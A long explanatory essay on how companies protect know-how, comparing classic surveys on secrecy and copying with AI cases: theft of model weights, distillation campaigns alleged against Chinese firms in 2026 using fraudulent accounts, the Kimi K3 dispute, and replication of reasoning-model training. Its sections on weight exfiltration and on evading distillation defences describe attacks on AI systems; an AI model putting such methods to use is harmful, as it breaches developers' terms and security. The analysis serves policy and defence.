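The biggest change since 1983 was in secrecy. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both surveys, using only the large companies from their own survey. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them by 1994. The two surveys used different scales and slightly different lists of methods, which could explain part of the change. But in a 1995 government pilot survey that used a scale like Yale's, secrecy also ranked just behind lead time and well ahead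 of patents.

Cohen and colleagues do not know why secrecy became more important. They suggest that companies facing more competition may have turned to it because it is quicker and cheaper to increase than a technological lead.

### More recent surveys

The American government now asks companies about some of the same methods. *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), reports that 28 percent of companies that performed or paid for research in 2022 considered ordinary patents on inventions very important, and about 45 percent considered trade secrets very important. The NCSES figures for 2018 were 31 and 52 percent. A 2026 NCSES overview also reports that American companies rate trade secrets above patents.

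These questions don't cover lead time, so the answers can confirm that secrecy still ranks above patents, but not that lead time ranks above both. Most companies have little to protect by either method. NCSES's *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type* reports that in 2018, 91 percent of all American companies, including those that did no research, said patents were not at all important to them, and 81 percent said the same of trade secrets.

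European surveys have also generally found that companies rely more on lead time and secrecy than on patents. But when researchers put the Carnegie Mellon questions to Japanese managers in the 1990s, the managers rated patents among the most effective methods and secrecy as the least effective of the main ones. The ranking therefore depends on a country's laws and business habits as well as on the technology.

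### Lead time, secrecy and tacit knowledge

Lead time is a result as well as a method of protection. A company may be ahead because its engineers know things that nobody else does, or because it started earlier, spent more or bought the right machines first. The high scores for lead time and learning curves therefore do not by themselves show that tacit knowledge protects companies. In a comment published with the paper by Levin and colleagues, the economist Zvi Griliches agreed that a long lead was good to have, but asked how a company was supposed to get one.

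If lead time protects a company because its inventions are hard to copy, industries that rate lead time highly should also report that copying is slow and expensive. Levin and colleagues found almost no such relationship in the Yale answers. Most correlations were statistically insignificant, and none of the others reached 0.15. They suggest that being first can be profitable even when copying is quick and cheap. A company that is alone in a market for a year can win customers and build a reputation, and it may keep both after a competitor matches its product.

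Learning curves are more closely tied to know-how, but they also reflect better machines and larger orders, as in chipmaking. The Carnegie Mellon survey replaced them with a combined category, "manufacturing facilities and know-how", which has the same problem because it includes both a factory and the ability to run it.

Secrecy may be closer to the opposite of tacit knowledge, because a company needs to keep a recipe secret only if somebody could pass it on. Managers who rely on secrecy probably believe that much of their valuable knowledge could leak in words or files. Companies also try to stop it from leaking through people. In 2021, 28 percent of American manufacturers used nondisclosure agreements or noncompete clauses, while only 8 percent had ordinary patents on inventions, according to NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry*. A nondisclosure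 agreement forbids employees to reveal information, and a noncompete clause stops them from taking their skills to a rival. The survey counts the two together, so it can't show which kind of loss worries companies more.

All these surveys also depend on managers' opinions. Griliches doubted that one manager's score of five meant the same as another's, and answers varied a lot even within an industry. Managers may prefer to credit their company's success to speed and skill rather than to luck or a well-known brand. Averages can also hide a method's importance because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a method that protects only a tenth of a company's innovations might protect the ones that earn nearly all its money.

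### How quickly and cheaply rivals copy

Estimates of the time and cost of copying are more useful here than ratings, because their units mean the same to everyone. Levin and colleagues asked managers how long it would take to copy a competitor's invention well enough to have a significant effect on the market, and took the median answer for each industry. The answers about unpatented inventions are the most relevant, because patent law did not add to the time or cost of copying them.

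Managers estimated that copying a typical unpatented product would take a year or less in 85 of 129 industries. Copying a major one would take between one and three years in 89 industries and more than three years in only 15, including two where managers thought nobody could copy it in time to matter. They estimated that copying a major unpatented product would usually cost between half and all of the original research and development cost. Copying a typical one would cost half or less of the original amount in just over half of the industries.

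Processes took only slightly longer to copy than products. This is surprising if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, because a competitor can buy and take apart a product but usually not the process that made it.

These are estimates of what a company could do, and managers may be too confident about how fast they could catch up. A 1981 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues drew more on actual copies. It covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States, and Mansfield summarises it in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Rivals had copied 34 of the products, and the innovating companies estimated the time and cost of copying the other 14. The costs covered everything needed to bring a legal copy to market, including research, factory equipment and the start of marketing.

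On average, a copy cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long. Rivals had copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. The companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11 percent, though by about 30 percent for drugs.

Two of the unpatented products would have been cheaper and quicker to copy if their makers had patented them, because a patent would have revealed information the makers were keeping secret. In these cases at least, part of the obstacle to copying was explicit knowledge.

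Copying costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, copying cost less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what inventing the product had cost. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much. Mansfield says this was often because the innovator had superior know-how from long, specialised experience with related products, which patents did not reveal and rivals could not easily get for some time. He describes this know-how as technical information, so some of it may have been written down in the innovator's files.

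The Soviet atomic bomb and the J-20 are near this end of the range, since each took about as long as the American original or longer. Someone who knew only these two cases would expect copying to be much harder than it usually is.

In another study, Mansfield asked 100 American companies how soon information reached their rivals. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and found out in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. By the Yale estimates, copying a major invention usually took one to three years, so a rival might have the details for a year or more before it had a competing product. The rival might have spent some of that time acquiring tacit skill, but it also had to build a production line and find customers. For a typical unpatented product, there was often little or no gap between learning the details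 and having a competing product, which left little time to learn skills that nobody could explain.

### How companies learn from their rivals

On the Yale survey's seven-point scale, managers gave hiring a rival's staff an average of only 4.1 as a way to learn about new products, below doing their own research (5.0), taking the product apart (4.8) and paying for a licence (4.6). That is lower than we would expect if know-how spreads mainly through people. But when Levin and colleagues sorted the industries into three groups by how companies learned about new processes, hiring a rival's researchers scored 5.1 in a group of 43 industries, higher than any other method, and 2.4 in a group of 19. The groups did not fit the data very well, but they suggest that personal contact matters much more in some industries than in others.

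Managers thought the best way to learn about a rival's technology was to do research themselves. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) offered an explanation in *Innovation and Learning*, arguing that companies do research partly to be able to learn from others. They developed the idea in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), whose title refers to a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. Gilli and Gilli later applied the term to weapons.

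This ability depends mostly on what a company already knows. For example, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, a company that has worked on a problem can tell which parts of a rival's paper matter, and its engineers can often guess what the paper leaves out. It can gain this background from manufacturing or from training its staff as well as from research. Cohen and Levinthal add that one expert is not enough, because colleagues must know enough to understand and use what the expert brings back.

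Their argument helps explain why managers thought so few companies could copy a major invention, even though copying was fairly quick. In most industries, the median answer was five or fewer. These competitors already had laboratories, suppliers and trained staff, as the Soviet aircraft industry did when it copied the B-29. Mansfield's figure of 65 percent includes the cost of copying one product, but not the years of earlier work that enabled a company to copy it. A newcomer would have to pay for some of that work too.

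Absorptive capacity differs from tacit knowledge, since much of what prepares a company to learn comes from textbooks and ordinary scientific training. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this capacity builds up over time, so a company that doesn't invest in a field early may find it very hard to enter later. They tested their theory partly with answers from the Yale survey, so their results don't provide fully independent support for it.

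## Copying a finished AI model by taking its weights or training on its answers

A company that copies a rival's product usually has to work out how to make it. With a finished AI model it can skip that step, because the model is a file, and anyone who has the file can run it. A company without the file can instead ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which AI researchers call distillation. Copying the file reproduces the model exactly, while distillation produces a different model with some of the original's abilities. A company can do distillation well only if it already knows how to train models.

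### An exact copy

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) fits in a one-terabyte file if each parameter takes up one byte. A portable hard drive can hold a file that size. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) estimated that the files of leading models run to several terabytes. Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

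Klaus Fuchs's package described what Soviet engineers had to build, and they needed four years to build it. Someone who copies a model's weights has nothing to build, because the weights are both the complete description and the product. With the same software and settings, the copy is exactly as capable as the original, and a computer can confirm in minutes or hours that no number has changed. A copy of a bomb could not be checked this way because no complete description of the bomb existed.

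A model's weights already reflect its developers' skill, so anyone who has them can use the model without that skill. Toner told the senators that a thief would get a model's capabilities without needing the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

### What the holder still needs

Running a one-terabyte model takes at least eight of Nvidia's widely used H200 AI chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. One server holds about that many. Free software can already run many published models, though engineers might have to adapt it to a secret model with an unusual design. A small technical team could probably do this. Serving millions of customers is much harder, because it takes many thousands of chips and people who can keep them running.

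Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that customers mostly buy a service, of which the weights are only one part. The service also includes the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, a search system that supplies current information, and a company that customers can hold to a contract. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a very capable model, Kimi K3. Although Moonshot owned the weights, within days it had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand.

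In a short forum post, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. But an army or intelligence agency that wanted the model for its own work would not need customers. The difficulty of running a large service therefore protects a developer's sales better than it protects a country's lead.

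### What the file leaves out

The weights do not include the training data, the code that trained the model, or any record of the experiments that failed. Someone who has only the weights can use the model immediately but may not be able to train a better one.

This is partly why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weights and algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how that improve AI models) as separate things to protect. Under their scheme, a developer that thought its weights were the more likely target might guard them at the fourth of five security levels and its insights only at the second. The researchers also warn that stolen insights could save a rival years of work.

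A stolen model loses value as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a newcomer could match the stolen model with an eighth of the compute. A thief who could not improve the model would fall behind, as Soviet chipmakers did when their copies took years to finish.

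Having a model's weights can also help someone learn to build models, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The holder can also train the model further for a particular purpose, which costs far less than training a new one, or use it to write software and produce training data. A laboratory that already trains large models would gain the most, because it has the prior knowledge needed to make use of new knowledge, which Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

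### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

The leak showed that people needed little skill to use a model once they had the file. Because Meta had also published a paper explaining how it trained the models, the leak could not show how far a rival would get in building a successor from the weights alone. That July, Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2. Several companies now publish the weights of strong models, so a copier often doesn't need to steal them.

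The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Toner listed three known thefts from the American AI industry, and none of them involved weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to the leading developers.

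By early December 2026, no theft of a leading American developer's weights had become public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a victim may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it. If one has happened, the lack of public cases means that nobody outside the operation can say how much a rival gained from the stolen weights.

### How a model learns from another model's answers

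Distillation leaves much more evidence, because the copier has to use the original model. The original is called the teacher, and the model trained on its answers is called the student.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows and then picks one. If developers can see the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match them by minimising this quantity, called the loss:

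L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for the token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the models' vocabulary. Developers average the loss over all positions in the training text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. A student that gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has a loss of about 0.60, using natural logarithms. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of about 0.38. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, so the student learns that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

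An outsider usually sees only the text that the teacher writes. The loss is then simpler:

L = −log q(w)

where w is the token the teacher actually wrote. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the student's loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51, and it learns nothing about Sydney. But if the outsider asked the same question thousands of times, the teacher would write "Sydney" in about 8 percent of the answers, and the average of this simpler loss would come to 0.60 again. Text alone can therefore teach the student the same thing, as long as the copier collects enough of it.

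Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, developed the version with visible probabilities in 2015. Toner explains that they designed it for image and speech recognition, and that distillation now often means using one model to write training data for another. Developers openly distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheap and fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, describes distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as a way to transfer abilities to a smaller model with very little loss of performance. Such a transfer is easier for a company with full access to the teacher than for an outsider. The Forum adds that an outsider's results depend on how many answers it can collect and how much training compute it has.

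A student model learns a skill from examples without anyone explaining it, much as an apprentice does. The copier does not need to know how the teacher model produces its answers, or even how that model was trained. But the copier needs a capable student model, the chips to train it and engineers who know how. For this reason, Toner says, a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation, but can use it to shorten or skip some stages of making its own.

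*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers also using the teacher, a stronger model, to remove errors from their training data and to grade their own model's attempts at a problem. Grading is useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. A simple program can decide when to reward an answer in arithmetic, but judging a large piece of software takes a very capable grader.

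### The accusations of 2026

American developers forbid customers to use their models to train competing ones. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

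None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who alleged that it had trained its models on pirated books. The settlement is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether distillation works.

OpenAI had already made a similar accusation in a letter to a House of Representatives committee. CNAS's summary of the letter gives no count of exchanges. It reports that OpenAI had seen the copiers change their methods in response to new protections and called them part of a "maturing ecosystem". Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name the company behind it.

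Anthropic published much larger numbers in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It counted over different periods, so the daily averages in this table are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
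| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that Alibaba, besides using Claude's answers, had Claude help develop the systems in which Alibaba trains its own models.

The American government had taken up the accusations by April, when, according to CNAS, a White House memorandum said that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models. Toner, however, had told the Senate in April that she thought the evidence of distillation was strong, but that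 distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so closely. Other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, seemed to her at least as important, and she warned against making policy as if Chinese progress rested only on theft.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much better their models became. Some of their dates are also hard to follow. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those two came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

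CNAS bases its argument on the volume of text. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of that would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples DeepSeek reportedly used to train R1. A third would actually be 8 to 21 times as large. More importantly, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The comparison is much stronger for MiniMax, and for DeepSeek's far larger campaign in July.

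CNAS also reasons that these companies are skilled and face fierce competition, so using distillation would be a remarkable mistake if it weren't worthwhile. This is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it may help only a little, since companies also do things with small benefits, especially when a rival is doing them too.

China's government denies that its companies depend on American models. In July it said that the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that by September the government was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

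Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it supports export controls on AI chips. It says people who don't know about distillation wrongly take the progress of Chinese companies as proof that the controls have failed. This interest is a reason to want independent evidence of how useful the exchanges were, though it doesn't make Anthropic's counts wrong.

### Kimi K3

The argument became a diplomatic dispute over Kimi K3, the model whose popularity overwhelmed Moonshot's servers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot announced it as an open-weight model, meaning anyone would be able to download its weights. According to Taboga, K3 scored 57 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of long office projects that end in a spreadsheet, presentation or memo, only Fable 5 did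 better.

On 22 July 2026, about a week after the release, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 through large-scale distillation of Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The American agencies repeated the charge in September.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a new model in a record 15 days. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that other AI experts called the accusation reckless or political, and said that officials had not justified it and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on distilled data.

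Xian's reply is a strong argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, because two weeks is far too short to train a model of that size from scratch. But developers often add worked examples late in training, and MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its questions to a new Claude model. Some of Fable 5's answers could therefore have gone into the last stage of K3's training. Moonshot also had older Claude models to learn from. Its 3.4 million exchanges in the February report focused mostly on coding, tool use and multi-step tasks, which Taboga notes are the areas where K3 later did best.

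In a September report, Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and saved some of the answers for training. This doesn't settle the matter, because most of those requests went to Claude Opus, an older and less capable line than Fable, and Anthropic does not connect Fable 5 with K3.

Even if Fable 5 did contribute, Moonshot still needed the chips to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and the skill to run the training, a skill few companies have. Answers from Claude could have saved it some research and some of the cost of producing training data.

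The catch-up was also brief. A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which moved to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back finished models until a rival gets close, though Taboga found no public evidence of this.

### Whether imitation breaks down on long tasks

A student that does well on single questions may still do badly on a long task, where each step depends on the ones before it. Taboga gives the standard argument for this, which comes from research on teaching robots and driving programs by example:

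1. The student learns from the situations that its teacher got into.
2. Sooner or later the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and ends up in a situation that none of the examples cover.
3. It has not learned what to do there, so it is likely to make more mistakes, which take it further from anything it has seen.

If the student has a probability ε of going wrong at each step, and never recovers, the probability that it finishes T steps without going wrong is:

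P = (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, it will finish 90 percent of 10-step tasks without a mistake, but only 37 percent of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1 percent of 500-step tasks. A student model that seems almost as good as its teacher on short questions could therefore be nearly useless for a day's work on a large program.

If the student notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, however, only 0.1 percent of steps do lasting harm, and 90 percent of 100-step runs succeed. Taboga argues that distillation fails to pass on this ability to recover. The teacher's answers show what it does when things go well. The leading models learned to recover through reinforcement learning, in which they made their own mistakes and got a reward only if they still finished the task.

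The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. It assumes that errors are independent and that any departure from the teacher's path ruins the task. But there are many ways to write a working program, and a coding model that makes a mistake often gets an error message. The teacher also makes mistakes on long tasks, so a full record of its work includes examples of it correcting them. Recovering from basic errors in longer workflows was still a weakness of the leading AI systems themselves in February 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

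Taboga takes the argument from a 2011 paper by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell, who also proposed a remedy. They let the student act for itself, then ask the teacher what it would have done in the situations the student reached. This gives the student examples of how to continue from its own mistakes. The method resembles a craftsman correcting an apprentice's work instead of only demonstrating.

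Some of the campaigns Anthropic describes come close to this. Xiaomi ran coding sessions from its own models through Claude to produce training data. In the February case, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gave it a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. The argument about compounding errors applies much less to a student model trained this way, because it learns from its own attempts. However, the copier needs the compute and know-how to run this training. The argument therefore holds against copying answers alone, but it doesn't rule out distillation helping with long tasks.

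### How close the copies come

The best evidence would come from a developer training the same model twice, once with a rival's answers and once without, and comparing the results. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this for the leading Chinese models because they don't have the companies' training data or the answers the companies collected, and because each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

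According to CNAS, the research group Epoch AI made limited measurements on publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on particular benchmarks. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but its September report doesn't give the size of the gains. These results support the view that distillation works, but they can't show how much of a particular company's progress came from it.

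The pattern of benchmark scores is also ambiguous. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This could be because distillation passes on only the skills that copiers ask about, or equally because Chinese companies have put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

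K3 is hard to interpret for the same reason. It came second on a test of long projects, where pure imitation should fail. If Moonshot relied heavily on distillation, then distillation can bring a copier close to the leading models even on long tasks. If Moonshot did most of the work itself, K3's score mainly reflects the skill of its engineers and is weak evidence about distillation. The public evidence is consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

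Many customers find models from outside the leading American companies good enough. OpenRouter lets customers send requests to models from many companies. According to Taboga's figures, closed models from the four largest American developers fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 percent in July, though the volume they handled nearly tripled. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they can switch unusually easily. Many of the models they switched to may owe little to distillation, and lower prices also explain much of the change.

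Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly answered some customers' requests with Claude. Anyone who judged those companies' models by using them at the time may have been partly judging Claude.

American developers have made distillation harder by hiding or summarising the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A student model learns more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. According to Taboga, hiding it raises the cost of distillation but not of ordinary use. Anthropic admits that the Chinese companies have found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning, and it has kept changing its defences in response.

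Withholding a model protects it better, because rivals can start learning from a model on the day it goes on sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. But a developer that withholds its best model gives up most of the revenue from it.

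## Know-how inside AI laboratories

A rival that has a model's weights, or millions of its answers, still doesn't know how the developer made it. Published papers seldom explain this, because the leading American developers now say little about how they train their best models. They withhold how they clean and mix the training data, the order of the training stages, and the settings for each stage. They also know how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, and which small experiments are worth repeating at full size.

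A few developers have described this kind of work. In 2022 Meta published its engineers' logbook from training a model called OPT-175B. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the model suddenly got worse, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and reduced the size of each training step. Google's PaLM model also suddenly got worse about 20 times during training. Its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, but the same batches did no harm when the engineers used them to train an earlier copy of the model, so they did not fully understand what had caused the problem.

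Other know-how is expensive to discover and very easy to pass on. Training a language model takes roughly this much computation:

C = 6 × N × D

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. The result can be stated in half a sentence: about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and about one token for each. Its new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better with about the same compute.

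Judgement about which experiments to scale up is harder to write down. A technique that improves a small model may not help one a thousand times larger, and even a rich laboratory can afford few full-size runs. Researchers extrapolate from small runs, but they must decide how far to trust the trend, much as bomb designers decided how far to trust their computer programs. If AI laboratories have important tacit knowledge, it is probably this judgement, though nobody has measured how much better experienced researchers are at it.

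### Insights short enough for a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count methods for training a model, for improving it afterwards and for running it cheaply as algorithmic insights, but not raw data or methods that are already public. They describe insights by six properties:

| Property | What it means for a particular insight |
|---|---|
| Size | Whether one person could remember it, or it takes tens of thousands of lines of code |
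| Access | How many employees need it for their work |
| Medium | Whether it is in code, documents, slides or somebody's head |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can detect it from how a model behaves |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models, tasks and chips |
| Shelf life | How soon it will be out of date, or somebody else will discover it |

Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks. Transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would gain from it.

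The RAND researchers drew on 20 experts in AI and security, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. The experts rated how feasible various kinds of theft were and how well defences would work. The researchers also searched the literature and held follow-up interviews, and they identified 44 ways an insight could get out. The experts thought attackers at every level of ability could exploit people, including employees who say too much at conferences or parties.

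The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Toner told the Senate that AI companies' secrets can often be stated in a few sentences, and that researchers frequently take them from one employer to the next.

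This is expert opinion about how insights could leak, and the RAND researchers did not estimate how much a rival would gain from any particular insight. But if the experts are right, much of the know-how in AI is secret rather than tacit. Secrecy is weaker protection, because a laboratory with the chips, data and engineers to use a secret can learn it from a single conversation.

Guarding secrets also makes a laboratory's own work harder. At RAND's strictest security level, researchers on different subjects would work in separate, isolated buildings. Someone choosing training data would not know who was developing the recipe for using it, and could get only a summary of that work, checked by a security officer. These restrictions would reduce leaks, but researchers would probably also learn more slowly.

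### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 wrote out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI said it had trained the model to do this through reinforcement learning, and published charts showing that o1 got better with more training and with more time to reason before answering. It also published a few complete examples of the reasoning, but it kept the training method secret and hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

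Outsiders therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what its results looked like. Many guessed that the method was complicated. Some thought OpenAI searched through a tree of possible steps, and others thought it trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas without much success, then found that a simpler method worked.

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. This was 130 days after the o1 preview and, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), 130 days after a closed model had first reached R1's level.

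The central experiment in the paper used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a simple program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training strengthened those that did better than the rest of the group. If r is the reward for one answer, m the group's average reward and s its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is:

A = (r − m) / s

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer an advantage of about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely. During training, the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. OpenAI had reported 74 percent for o1.

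DeepSeek had published this way of comparing answers in February 2024, so it already had part of the method when o1 appeared. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced a model that it had trained in a broadly similar way, also without tree search. Once o1 had shown that reasoning could be trained, other laboratories soon found ways to do it. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, so they could not have brought the insight from America. Distillation may also have helped DeepSeek, though OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning.

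Other groups could then test how much a written method leaves out, because DeepSeek published its paper without its training data or training code. Within days, researchers at Berkeley used the same general approach to teach a small model a number game for less than $30. This confirmed that the approach worked, but the game was far easier than the problems R1 could solve.

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University attempted a closer replication. DeepSeek had applied its method to an open-weight model from Alibaba and scored 47 percent on the mathematics contest. The team started from the same model, followed the published method and got only 30 percent. It then found the faults one at a time. For example, when the model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team began replacing such problems with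 ones with mixed results, which raised the score from 42 to 50 percent. It published all its fixes in March 2025, eight weeks after R1 came out.

The published recipe was therefore incomplete, as the early articles on the TEA laser had been. But the team worked out the missing details without visiting DeepSeek, and could put them into words afterwards. The team was experienced and had plenty of chips, though, and a weaker one might have stayed at 30 percent.

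### Hiring from rivals

If researchers carry know-how in their heads, a company should be able to catch up by hiring them. Meta tried this on an unusual scale. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, although the company had one of the world's largest supplies of AI chips. Business Insider reported that only three of the 14 people who wrote the first LLaMA paper still worked at Meta.

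That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory. Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million. One recruit, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI and became the laboratory's chief scientist. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Epoch AI gave it a score of 155.1 on an index that combines many tests, about what OpenAI and Anthropic models had scored two months earlier.

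Meta had moved much closer to the leaders within a year, as SMIC had after hiring Liang Mong-song. Hiring was probably part of the reason, but Meta had also reorganised its research and was spending heavily on chips. The score is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 151 to 164.

Start-ups founded by former OpenAI staff have had very different results. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and several of them had worked together on GPT-3, then the leading language model. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in Raschka's comparison. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with former colleagues in February 2025 and raised $2 billion. By January 2026, the company had released a tool for adapting other developers' models but no leading model of its own, and two of its co-founders had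 returned to OpenAI. It was less than a year old, so this is weak evidence about whether its staff had the right skills.

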